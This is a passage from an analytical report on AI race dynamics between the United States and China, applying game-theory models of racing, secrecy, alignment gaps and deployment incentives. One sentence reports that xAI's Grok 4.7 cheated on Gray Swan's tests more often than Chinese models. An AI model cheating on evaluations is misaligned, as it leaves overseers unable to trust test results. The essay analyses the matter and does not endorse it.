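The models so far are about accidents, but international relations scholars have argued for decades over whether equal rivals are less likely to fight. Balance-of-power theory holds that a state won't attack a rival of similar strength because it can't expect to win without heavy losses. Hans Morgenthau set out a classic version in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), but he recognized that no government can measure power exactly, so each tries to be stronger than its rival in case it has misjudged. The problem is worse with AI, where experts can't agree on how many months apart the two countries are.

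A. F. K. Organski argued the opposite in *World Politics* (1958). In his power-transition theory, peace is most secure when one state is clearly dominant, because a weak challenger can't win and the dominant state has no need to fight. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state and starts to overtake it. The challenger's dissatisfaction matters, because the American economy overtook the British one in the late nineteenth century without a war between them.

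Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), measuring each country's power by the size of its economy. Among the strongest rivals, they found no wars in periods when the two were clearly unequal, or when they were equal and neither was overtaking the other. War broke out in five of the ten periods when one was overtaking the other. Ten cases is a small sample, but a much larger study had a similar result. Stuart Bremer's "Dangerous Dyads" (1992) covered pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found war less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger, although whether they shared a border mattered more.

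Not all the evidence favours Organski. In 1972, J. David Singer, Bremer and John Stuckey studied the great powers as a group and found that an even spread of power went with less war in the nineteenth century and more war in the twentieth. Robert Powell's "Stability and the Distribution of Power" (1996) offers a reason for such mixed results. In his bargaining model, war is least likely when each state's share of the benefits matches its share of military power, so equal states and unequal states can both be at peace. A sudden shift in power is dangerous because the old division of benefits no longer matches the states' power.

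The statistics support the view that a clear imbalance is safer than equality, at least between two particular states. But most of the wars they cover took place before nuclear weapons existed, and the Soviet Union and the United States were near parity in those weapons for about two decades without fighting each other. A country that fell behind in AI could also remain equal in nuclear weapons, which would still give its rival good reason not to attack. Some strategists would preserve a balance in AI by threatening to sabotage any state that pulls too far ahead, but this is also risky.

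### Why equal rivals might agree to stop

Close rivals may have the most reason to agree to a truce. A state far ahead would be giving up a victory it expects, and a state far behind would fear that the agreement would keep it behind permanently. Equal rivals give up only an even chance of winning and avoid the most dangerous kind of race.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas support this argument. With the same settings as in the table above, a mutual pause can hold between equal rivals if the harm from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of victory. This minimum rises to 2.8 with a gap of 0.1 and to 3.9 with a gap of 0.3. The laggard is always the less willing side, because the leader becomes more willing to pause as its lead grows.

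The history of arms control fits reasonably well with the idea that states agree to limits more readily when they are nearly equal. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused because the Americans would have kept their bombs in the meantime while it had none. By the time the two countries began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, and they reached two agreements in 1972. Unequal states can agree too. In 1922 Japan accepted a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, but it came to resent the ratio and renounced the treaty in 1934.

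Anthropic claims that safety talks with China will go best while the United States is well ahead, which conflicts with the idea that near-equality makes the race safer. A large lead gives the leader more to bargain with and may persuade the laggard to negotiate, but it doesn't remove the laggard's reason to cheat later. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that reason grows with the gap.

Equality isn't enough for a truce, though, because each rival needs some assurance that the other has paused. If one of them can't show what its systems are doing, both may race even though both wanted to stop.

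### How large the gap is in late 2026

The United States is ahead of China in AI capability, and most estimates of its lead fall between three and eight months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which gives the most recent estimate and one of the shortest, compares open-weight models with the best publicly available closed ones. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An earlier Anthropic model had matched Kimi's score 93 days before, so on this index the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind.

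The lag depends on when you measure it. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will shrink again when a stronger Chinese model comes out. Headlines on the day of a Chinese release therefore tend to make the race look closer than it is on average.

Other measures put China further behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated in May that DeepSeek's V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two with data that developers could not have trained on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. No Chinese model led Epoch's index during that period.

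Percentages make the gap sound smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to about 3 per cent, from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index, a figure that China Daily dates to March. The two sources probably measure different things, since the gap is unlikely to have been 2.7 per cent in March and 9 per cent in May. It is also hard to tell from a percentage how far behind one side is in time. On the index that Raschka used, a three-month lag corresponded to a score about 8 per cent lower.

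Much of the disagreement probably comes from which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions. The comparison covers open-weight models from any country, but it gives good reason to trust private tests more when judging China's progress.

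The gap also varies by skill. In July UK AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and its later results suggest the gap has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The joint British and American assessment from NIST shows how such a lag can affect performance in practice. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of control in 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average. A general in either country might care more about these differences than about an overall score.

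These figures exclude secret military systems and models that companies keep for their own use. The lead could also grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and predicts that this interval would stretch to 12 months or more if the company lost all access to computing abroad.

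### What the models imply at that size

None of the race models measures capability in months, so using them means converting a lead in months into their units. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a gap of 1 equals the speed a state could gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save a year, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.25. The table applies their formula with an enmity of 0.9.

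| American lead | Chance of disaster if dropping all precautions saves 6 months | If it saves 12 months | If it saves 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 44% | 72% | 86% |
| 6 months | none | 44% | 72% |
| 8 months | none | 26% | 63% |

These percentages are not reliable as forecasts, because the model exaggerates how surely a small lead decides the race. They do show that a lead's value depends on how much time a rival could save by being careless, which nobody has measured. If both states learned to make AI safe more quickly, skipping safety work would save less time, and the same lead would offer more protection. Interpretability research could help do this even if it gave neither state an advantage.

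In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing instead of pausing adds 0.15 on the capability scale. If racing saves six months and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory is good, both states race when the American lead is three months. When the lead is eight months, the United States pauses and China races. Published estimates of the lead therefore fall on both sides of the threshold between these outcomes, and an American government that relied on the wrong estimate could race when it had no need to.

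*Safety Not Guaranteed* implies that the effect of near-equality depends on how hostile the two governments are. If they are only moderately hostile, a Chinese developer that draws level adds to the danger. If they are very hostile, and a gap of a few months counts as close, China already has reason to gamble and the risk would fall if it caught up. In Organski's power-transition theory, the concern is whether China is overtaking the United States, and so far China has narrowed the gap but not overtaken. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months. But the theory concerns a nation's total power, so a lead in AI would matter mainly once AI had changed the size of economies or the strength of armies.

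In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that a government thinking of slowing down needs to know how large the gap would be afterwards, which none of these measures tries to estimate. They divide Chinese capability into a part that China develops itself and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and stops for three months. The lead falls to three months if China carries on at full speed, but only to four and a half if half of China's progress depends on new American models.

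## Judging what happens when only one side can see the other

Chinese companies publish more of their strongest models than American ones do, so the United States can see more of its rival's AI than China can. A state that can't see its rival's AI might become frightened and therefore careless. But it might also stay calm, because it doesn't know that the rival is close behind.

### Three levels of knowledge

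Emery-Xu and colleagues start from the basic race model of Armstrong and colleagues and add luck. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer doesn't always win:

chance of winning = e^(m × own performance) ÷ [e^(m × own performance) + e^(m × rival's performance)]

Here e is about 2.72 and m is decisiveness. When m is 0, each side wins half the time whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20.

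Each state draws its capability at random from a range that both know. The paper compares three situations:

- Neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same safety level.
- Each state knows only its own capability. A strong state is more careful because it can afford to lose some speed, and a weak one takes more risks.
- Both states know both capabilities, and they take the most risk when they are nearly level.

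A race is never riskier when neither side knows even its own strength than when each side knows only its own. The next table shows how large the difference can be, applying the paper's formulas to the extreme case in which the better performer always wins, with an enmity of 0.9.

| Range of capabilities | Neither knows even its own | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% chance of disaster | 65% | 63% |
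| 0 to 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0 to 2 | none | 30% | 38% |

Whether public knowledge is better than private knowledge depends on how widely capabilities vary and how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated the middle row at different levels of decisiveness (m). Public knowledge was safer when m was below about 6 and riskier above that, although the two were almost equal again in the extreme case.

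To see what 6 means, suppose as before that dropping every precaution would save a year, so a three-month lead is a gap of 0.25. If both states were equally careful, the leader would win about 82 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, anyone who thinks a three-month lead gives a smaller chance of winning than that should prefer both states to know their relative positions.

### Why knowing more can help or harm

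Public knowledge makes states safer when it shows them that they are far apart in the race, because the laggard sees that a shortcut on safety wouldn't be enough to win and the leader sees that it has time to be careful. If they learn that they are close, each has more reason to take a shortcut, since even a small one could be enough to win.

When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states. A weak state expects to lose unless it takes risky shortcuts, and if its rival is also weak, those shortcuts guarantee a win. Giving luck a larger role in the race (lower decisiveness) reduces this danger slowly. It reduces the danger much faster when close rivals can see each other's capability, because a small shortcut no longer decides the result. Public knowledge is therefore safer when decisiveness is low.

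A state that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether a shortcut would change anything, so it has little reason to take one. This doesn't count against interpretability, because "capability" in the model means how well placed a state is to win, not how well it understands why its AI behaves as it does. But the same engineers often study both, so a government that asks them whether its AI is safe may also learn that it is losing.

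In all three situations, the two states know the same amount about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying and voluntary disclosure to future work, so their results don't directly cover an open state facing a secretive one.

### Models in which one state watches the other

Scholars of nuclear weapons have studied one-sided knowledge for longer, though mostly to explain war rather than accidents. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that may be building a bomb and a rival that can observe its progress only imperfectly. Unless they make a deal, the rival waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. The rival can underestimate or overestimate the state's progress, so in the model some states get the bomb by surprise and some wars are fought over programmes that were not close to success.

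Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring may encourage a state to seek a bomb, plausibly because a rival that trusts its intelligence can wait longer before acting, which gives the programme more time. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes from their work that a measure that discourages one country may encourage another, so a government should assess each case separately.

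Debs and Monteiro (2013) take a more favourable view of openness in *Known Unknowns*. If a rival can see every military investment a state makes, the threat of attack deters the state from making dangerous ones, and peace holds. If the rival can't see them, the state may try to finish a weapon before the rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. This applies to AI only if a rival could stop a programme by force.

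A state could avoid such suspicion by being open, but it often has reasons not to be. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that states gain from keeping each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a weaker state that can refuse inspection and interfere with its rival's intelligence. Only the rival knows how good that intelligence is, so even when just one side is spying, the other may not know how much its rival has learned.

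*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models the closest parallel to a gap in self-understanding. One state can spend resources to learn its own strength privately before its rival makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The rival doesn't know whether the state has done this. Suppose war would be worth either 0.3 or 0.5 to the first state, with equal odds, and the rival offers 0.35. The first state accepts if it has learned that it is weak. If it hasn't investigated, it expects 0.4 from war, so it refuses and the two fight.

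Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when learning takes a moderate amount of resources. The rival can assume that the state has looked if learning takes very few resources, and that it hasn't if learning takes a great many. Interpretability research is arguably in between, since it takes substantial resources and only partly succeeds. A government known to have good tools for studying its AI may therefore be harder to bargain with than one that has none, because outsiders can't tell what it has learned.

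### A worked example

None of these models covers the case where an open state chooses how careful to be without seeing its rival's progress. The hypothetical example below does, using illustrative numbers.

An open state can't see whether its secretive rival is close or distant. The open state can be careful, with a safety level of 1, or fast, with a safety level of 0.6. The rival's safety level is 0.5 and enmity is 0.9. Losing is worth 0.05 to the open state, because the rival's victory ends in disaster half the time and is worth 0.1 otherwise.

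Against a distant rival, the open state wins 95 per cent of the time if it is careful and 99 per cent if it is fast. Against a close rival, it wins 50 per cent of the time if it is careful and 90 per cent if it is fast. The logistic formula gives roughly these chances when m is 5.5.

| Rival | Choice | Average value to the open state | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | Careful | 0.953 | 2.5% |
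| Distant | Fast | 0.595 | 40% |
| Close | Careful | 0.525 | 25% |
| Close | Fast | 0.545 | 41% |

The open state gains only 0.02 from going fast if the rival is close, but loses about 0.36 if the rival is distant. It will therefore go fast only if it is at least about 95 per cent sure the rival is close.

Secrecy makes the race safer here if the rival really is close, because an open state that is only worried about this stays careful. The chance of disaster is then 25 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if the open state could see that the rival was close and went fast. But if a distant rival boasts so convincingly that the open state becomes almost certain it is close, the chance of disaster rises from 2.5 to 40 per cent. That increase is more than twice the reduction that secrecy brings when the rival is close.

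The 95 per cent threshold depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If the open state could go just as fast while keeping a safety level of 0.7, it would rush once it was about 70 per cent sure that the rival was close. Good interpretability might make this possible by letting engineers hurry at less risk. The state would then rush on weaker evidence, but its haste would also do less damage. With enmity at 0.5, the open state would stay careful even if it were certain that the rival was close.

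The example also holds the rival's behaviour fixed. A secretive state that can see the open state's progress knows when the two are close, and may cut corners for that reason. Its secrecy would then ease the pressure only on the open state.

### The missile gap

The United States was the open state in the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet officials could follow American programmes through newspapers and congressional hearings, while American intelligence had only patchy coverage of Soviet territory until satellites improved it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took advantage of this. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount his claim in October 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". They say he hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give way.

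The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built faster instead of giving up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 such missiles by 1961, while the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. They argue that the United States took risks because it believed it was weak, and that the race might have been avoided if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real strength.

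This looks like the false alarm in the example, but the timing fits only partly. President Eisenhower had given long-range missiles top priority in 1955, and the first American one made a test flight in June 1957, months before Khrushchev's boast. Much of the later growth also came after the alarm was over. In September 1961 an American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Desmond Ball argues in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the Kennedy administration settled on about 1,000 of its main missile largely through bargaining with the Air Force and Congress, when it already knew there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour.

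Soviet secrecy probably made the American build-up larger and easier to justify, but it didn't start the build-up, which continued after the United States learned the truth. The main danger also differed from the one in the model. The United States built more missiles than it needed, whereas the model is about a disaster caused by careless development.

Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of spy plane photographs that he couldn't show his critics without revealing how he had got them. An intelligence analyst with a source inside a foreign AI laboratory would have the same problem. The source's reports might reassure a president but not the legislature or the companies that are racing.

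A state that has relied on secrecy may feel much less safe once its rival can see its true strength. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced publicly that the United States was far ahead, and the Soviet leaders realized that their bluff had failed. A year later they were installing shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much Khrushchev did this to protect Cuba and how much to make up for his weakness in long-range missiles.

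### Sputnik

The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 made it public that the space race was close. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and that Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. After the launch he sped the programme up, and the first American satellite reached orbit within four months.

In its hurry, the United States tried to launch a satellite in December 1957 on a rocket whose three working stages had never flown together. The rocket rose about a metre and exploded in front of television cameras. The Army then succeeded with a different rocket in January.

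The Soviet Union announced in 1955 that it intended to launch a satellite, so secrecy doesn't fully explain why the Americans were calm before Sputnik. According to Walter McDougall's history of the space race, *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), Eisenhower cared less about being first than about establishing that satellites could legally fly over other countries, so that American spy satellites could follow. He had information about the rival but didn't think he was in a race. Sputnik changed that mainly because the public could see it.

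Something similar could happen in AI. A government may ignore intelligence reports about a rival's models for months and then react within days to a public demonstration, even if its analysts learn little from it.

### South Africa's hidden bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa to show how secrecy can prevent a race. It worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had six by 1990, before dismantling them. They argue that rivals didn't speed up their own programmes because they didn't know how far behind they were. (The paper calls the first weapon thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simpler fission weapons.)

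South Africa's secret nuclear programme is weak evidence. Its neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up, and the superpowers already had thousands of weapons, so it is hard to say who would have raced if the programme had been public.

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme wasn't completely hidden. Jeffrey Richelson describes in *Spying on the Bomb* (2006) how a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert in 1977. Moscow told Washington, and several governments put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned the site. The discovery led to pressure because the states that made it were far stronger than South Africa. China and the United States are much closer to each other in AI, so neither could count on being able to pressure the other after a similar discovery.

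### What a rival can see of an AI programme

False alarms may be more likely with AI than with missiles, because the easiest things to see are poor evidence of capability. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that analysts can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but can't easily tell which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting AI is unless they have spies in the project. A data centre serving millions of customers looks much the same from above as one training a powerful new model.

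Honest disclosure can cause alarm too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish information about the models they use internally, but warns that competitors could speed up their own research if they learn that a company has shifted a large amount of computing power to internal work.

Even a safety warning can lead a rival to speed up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while others fixed the flaws. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models the dilemma behind such announcements, in which a laboratory finds proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publication helps others protect themselves, but dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects,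 so a competitor may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and that a competitor will speed up only if at least half of the warnings come from advanced ones. If the competitor sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would have the most to lose and many would keep quiet, so a warning would no longer be good evidence that a laboratory is advanced. In equilibrium, exactly half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the competitor speeds up after some warnings but not others.

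Paying laboratories to issue warnings then produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up the competitor. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or which kind of laboratory sent them, would not notice the problem. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel, which reaches fewer people, reduces the reaction to each public warning. In the model, if laboratories warn only to prevent an accident that would hurt them too, their warnings lower the overall risk even though the race speeds up.

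Ding writes about companies and notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But there is evidence that developers react to hints of a rival's progress. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### Hiding a broken promise to slow down

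Secrecy can hide whether a state has kept a promise to slow down, as well as how strong it is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that could agree to advance no faster than safety research, and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each company's newest models stay hidden for a fixed time before release, so a company that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its competitor notices.

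The hidden lead equals the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed speed. If the agreed speed is half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, a state that cheats gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed. That equals the shortest estimates of the current American lead over China.

How much the delay matters depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race regardless of what they can see. When it is very high, they can keep to the slower pace even with long delays, because neither wants to develop the technology faster than it can be made safe. When the risk is between these extremes, the agreement can last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

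Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that faster news isn't always better. In its model, a company can stop racing for good, and its competitor finds out after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, both may race until disaster, since a company that stopped would fall behind long before the other followed. But when each is only moderately confident that the other is rational, somewhat faster news can also do harm, because each company loses less by waiting and so prefers to see the other stop first.

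In both models, the two sides are equally hard to see. If one state released its AI models immediately and the other hid its models for six months, only the secretive state could build a hidden lead. The open state would have good reason to reject a slowdown, even if both sides sincerely wanted one. A Chinese government that publishes its companies' best models could reasonably make this objection to a pause with American companies that don't publish theirs. The objection would weaken as Chinese companies held back more of their models.

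### Secrecy and theft in simulation games

Games offer another way to study secrecy, because players can choose what to hide. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024. Teams act as the American and Chinese governments or as technology companies, and can take some actions in secret.

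When all research was public, the companies still almost always raced. But secrecy made agreements fragile. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. Players often condemned underhanded behaviour in public while doing it in secret. Building up cyber power also seemed more destabilising than building up armed forces, perhaps because teams could do more of it unseen.

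The games are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would. The findings are the impressions of three facilitators who helped design the game and had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules allowed secret research and cyberattacks, which must have encouraged players to use them. Many players also worked in AI or were training to, and may have arrived expecting a race.

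Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the side with the weaker AI could see into the stronger side's laboratories and copy what it found. A spy who copies an AI's weights obtains the AI itself, unlike one who photographs a missile. The models of one-sided knowledge mostly leave out this kind of theft.

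Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Spying could narrow a gap in AI much faster, and the victim might not notice. In the worked example, a state that wrongly believed its rival was still far behind would stay careful, but its chance of winning would have fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent.

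## Judging what an advantage in alignment does to the incentive to go first

A state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's has two reasons to hurry. Its haste is less likely to end in disaster, and if it waits, the rival may deploy something worse. It also has a reason to wait if its lead is long enough to use some of the time for safety work. How the other state responds depends on whether it is more afraid of a disaster or of its rival winning.

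### Why a shared disaster restrains nobody

Tan models the last decision in a race, when either state could deploy its AI. The state that deploys first pays a cost, I. With probability p its AI is aligned, and it wins a prize worth V while the other state gets nothing. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that costs each state D, whoever deployed it. On average, the two choices are worth:

going first = pV − (1 − p)D − I

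following = −(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

gain from going first = pV − I

Suppose the prize adds 100 to a state's payoff, deployment subtracts 20, a disaster subtracts 500, and each state's AI has a 0.8 chance of being aligned. The expected payoff is then −40 for going first and −100 for following, so going first is better by 60. If the disaster were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −940 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 60.

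Both states would prefer that nobody deployed, since each would then get 0. Tan calls the range where states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". With these numbers, a state with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth at least 150, while a state in a race deploys once it is worth 25. Someone who counted both states' losses would require it to be worth at least 275.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, as Tan points out. A state that decides against a first strike can expect to survive if its rival is deterred too. Waiting is then worth about 0, so the state has no reason to take a gamble worth −40. The AI model is bleaker because it assumes that if one state doesn't deploy, the other will.

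### The saviour premium

If the two systems aren't equally likely to be aligned, the disaster no longer cancels out:

gain from going first = p(self) × V − I + D × [p(self) − p(rival)]

The last term, the saviour premium, is the harm a state expects to prevent by deploying its own AI before its rival can deploy a more dangerous one.

| State's own chance of alignment | Rival's chance | Gain without the premium | Saviour premium | Total gain from going first |
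|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 50 | −100 | −50 |

The safer state's incentive to go first is now nearly three times as large. It would deploy even if the prize were worthless, because it gains 100 by preventing the rival's deployment and loses only 20 by deploying its own system. If the less safe state accepts these figures, it would rather let the other go first, because it is better off losing to the safer system than winning with its own.

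An acknowledged gap in alignment could therefore end the race, but only if the gap is wide and the disaster is bad enough. Against a rival at 0.9, a state at 0.8 still gains 10 by going first, and it prefers to follow only if its own chance is below about 0.78. If the disaster cost less than 250, the state at 0.7 would race too. Tan's finding that the size of the disaster makes no difference holds only between equally safe rivals. When one state is safer, a worse disaster strengthens its incentive to go first and weakens its rival's.

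Everything so far assumes that the two states agree about whose AI is safer. If each puts its own chance of building a safe AI at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.7, both expect to gain 170 by going first, and both rush. If the true figure is 0.7 for both, the winner runs a 30 per cent risk of the disaster it was trying to prevent.

Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the front to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk has presented his company xAI as a correction to misaligned competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described American-led AI as the only hedge against authoritarian versions. These companies can't all be the safest. In Gray Swan's tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated more often than any Chinese model.

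### Adding the fear of domination

Tan's follower gets nothing when the winner's AI is aligned, which is a mild way to describe losing a contest for world power. An aligned AI does what its own government wants, and the loser may expect that to include controlling the loser. The following extension, which is not part of Tan's paper, adds a cost K that the follower pays if the rival's AI turns out to be aligned:

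gain from going first = p(self) × V − I + D × [p(self) − p(rival)] + p(rival) × K

For the less safe state in the example, the gain is −50 + 0.9K. It turns positive once K exceeds about 56, so a state that would otherwise have stood aside races even though it knows its AI is the more dangerous one. A cost of 56 isn't extreme, since it is just over half the value of the prize and about a ninth of the cost of a disaster. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, it is an enmity of about 0.26.

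The next table shows how this state, whose own chance of alignment is 0.7, responds when its rival's AI becomes better aligned.

| Cost of domination (K) | Gain from going first if rival's chance is 0.7 | Gain if rival's chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 50 | 85 | −5 |
| 100 | 120 | 40 |
| 500 | 400 | 400 |
| 600 | 470 | 490 |

A rival's better alignment reassures a state because it makes a disaster less likely, but it also threatens the state because the rival is more likely to be able to direct its AI's power as it likes. The reassurance outweighs the threat as long as the state thinks domination is less bad than a disaster. But it may not be enough to stop the state from going first. At a K of 100, the rival's progress on alignment reduces the gain from going first by two thirds, and the state still goes first.

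The safer state can also fear domination, which adds to its already large gain from going first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This objection is about who would control the AI, so it would hold even if Chinese systems were perfectly aligned.

A government that wants its less careful rival to stand aside should therefore work on K as well as on its own AI. The measures that Patell and Guest collect for demonstrating restraint would do this if the rival found them credible. Tan suggests sharing the prize. In his model with equal chances of 0.8, the follower would need a guaranteed share of about 45 per cent to remove both states' reason to deploy too early. It's hard to imagine a government that expects to dominate the world giving away nearly half of the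 prize, or its rival trusting a promise to do so.

Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to remove the whole problem. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still help.

### What a state learns by examining its own AI

In this model, interpretability works by changing a state's estimate of the chance that its own AI is aligned. Suppose both states start at 0.8, and one of them can examine its system for a serious flaw. It expects a two-in-three chance of finding none, which would raise its estimate to 0.9, and a one-in-three chance of finding one, which would lower it to 0.6.

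A clean result raises the state's gain from going first from 60 to 120, while a flaw lowers it to −60, so the state would rather let its rival go first. The examination therefore usually makes the state keener to deploy, but it still lowers the average risk of disaster to about 13 per cent, from 20 per cent whichever state deploys without it. This is because the state deploys at a 10 per cent risk two times in three, and otherwise lets its rival deploy at a 20 per cent risk.

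If the tools missed half of the flaws, the average would fall only to about 17 per cent. If K exceeds 75, the risk returns to 20 per cent, because the state deploys even when it has found the flaw. A real developer could also try to repair the flaw, which the example leaves out. Better interpretability reduces the danger only if the state is willing to act on the flaws it finds, and the fear of domination makes it less willing.

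### Whether going first stops the rival

Tan's game ends when one state deploys, but in reality the rival might deploy its own AI a few months later. In the earlier example, the safer state's AI has a 0.9 chance of avoiding disaster and its rival's has a 0.7 chance. If going first is certain to stop the rival, the risk of disaster falls from 30 per cent to 10. If the rival deploys anyway, the world faces both risks and the total is 37 per cent, which is worse than if the safer state had never deployed. The saviour premium then drops from 100 to −35. The premium is positive only if going first has a better than one-in-four chance of stopping the rival.

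Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could get enough of an advantage over China to impose the outcome it wants. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to do so, and its advantage over China is much smaller. He criticizes advocates of racing for merging several claims into one: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States can get one soon, and that the attempt is worthwhile even if China responds in kind.

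The comparison with occupied countries is a little unfair. A state wouldn't need to remake China's politics to prevent one deployment, and might succeed by persuasion or by offering its own safer system. Still, people who argue that the careful side must go first need to explain what happens to the careless side's AI soon afterward, and few of them do.

### A model in which restraint can last

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result than Tan. In their model, two states each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating by neglecting safety. Exactly one state wins the race and receives A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A state that keeps to the normal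 pace while its rival accelerates still wins with probability x, which is less than a half.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Each cell in the table gives the average payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | Rival keeps to normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps to normal pace | 60 | 44 − c |
| State accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

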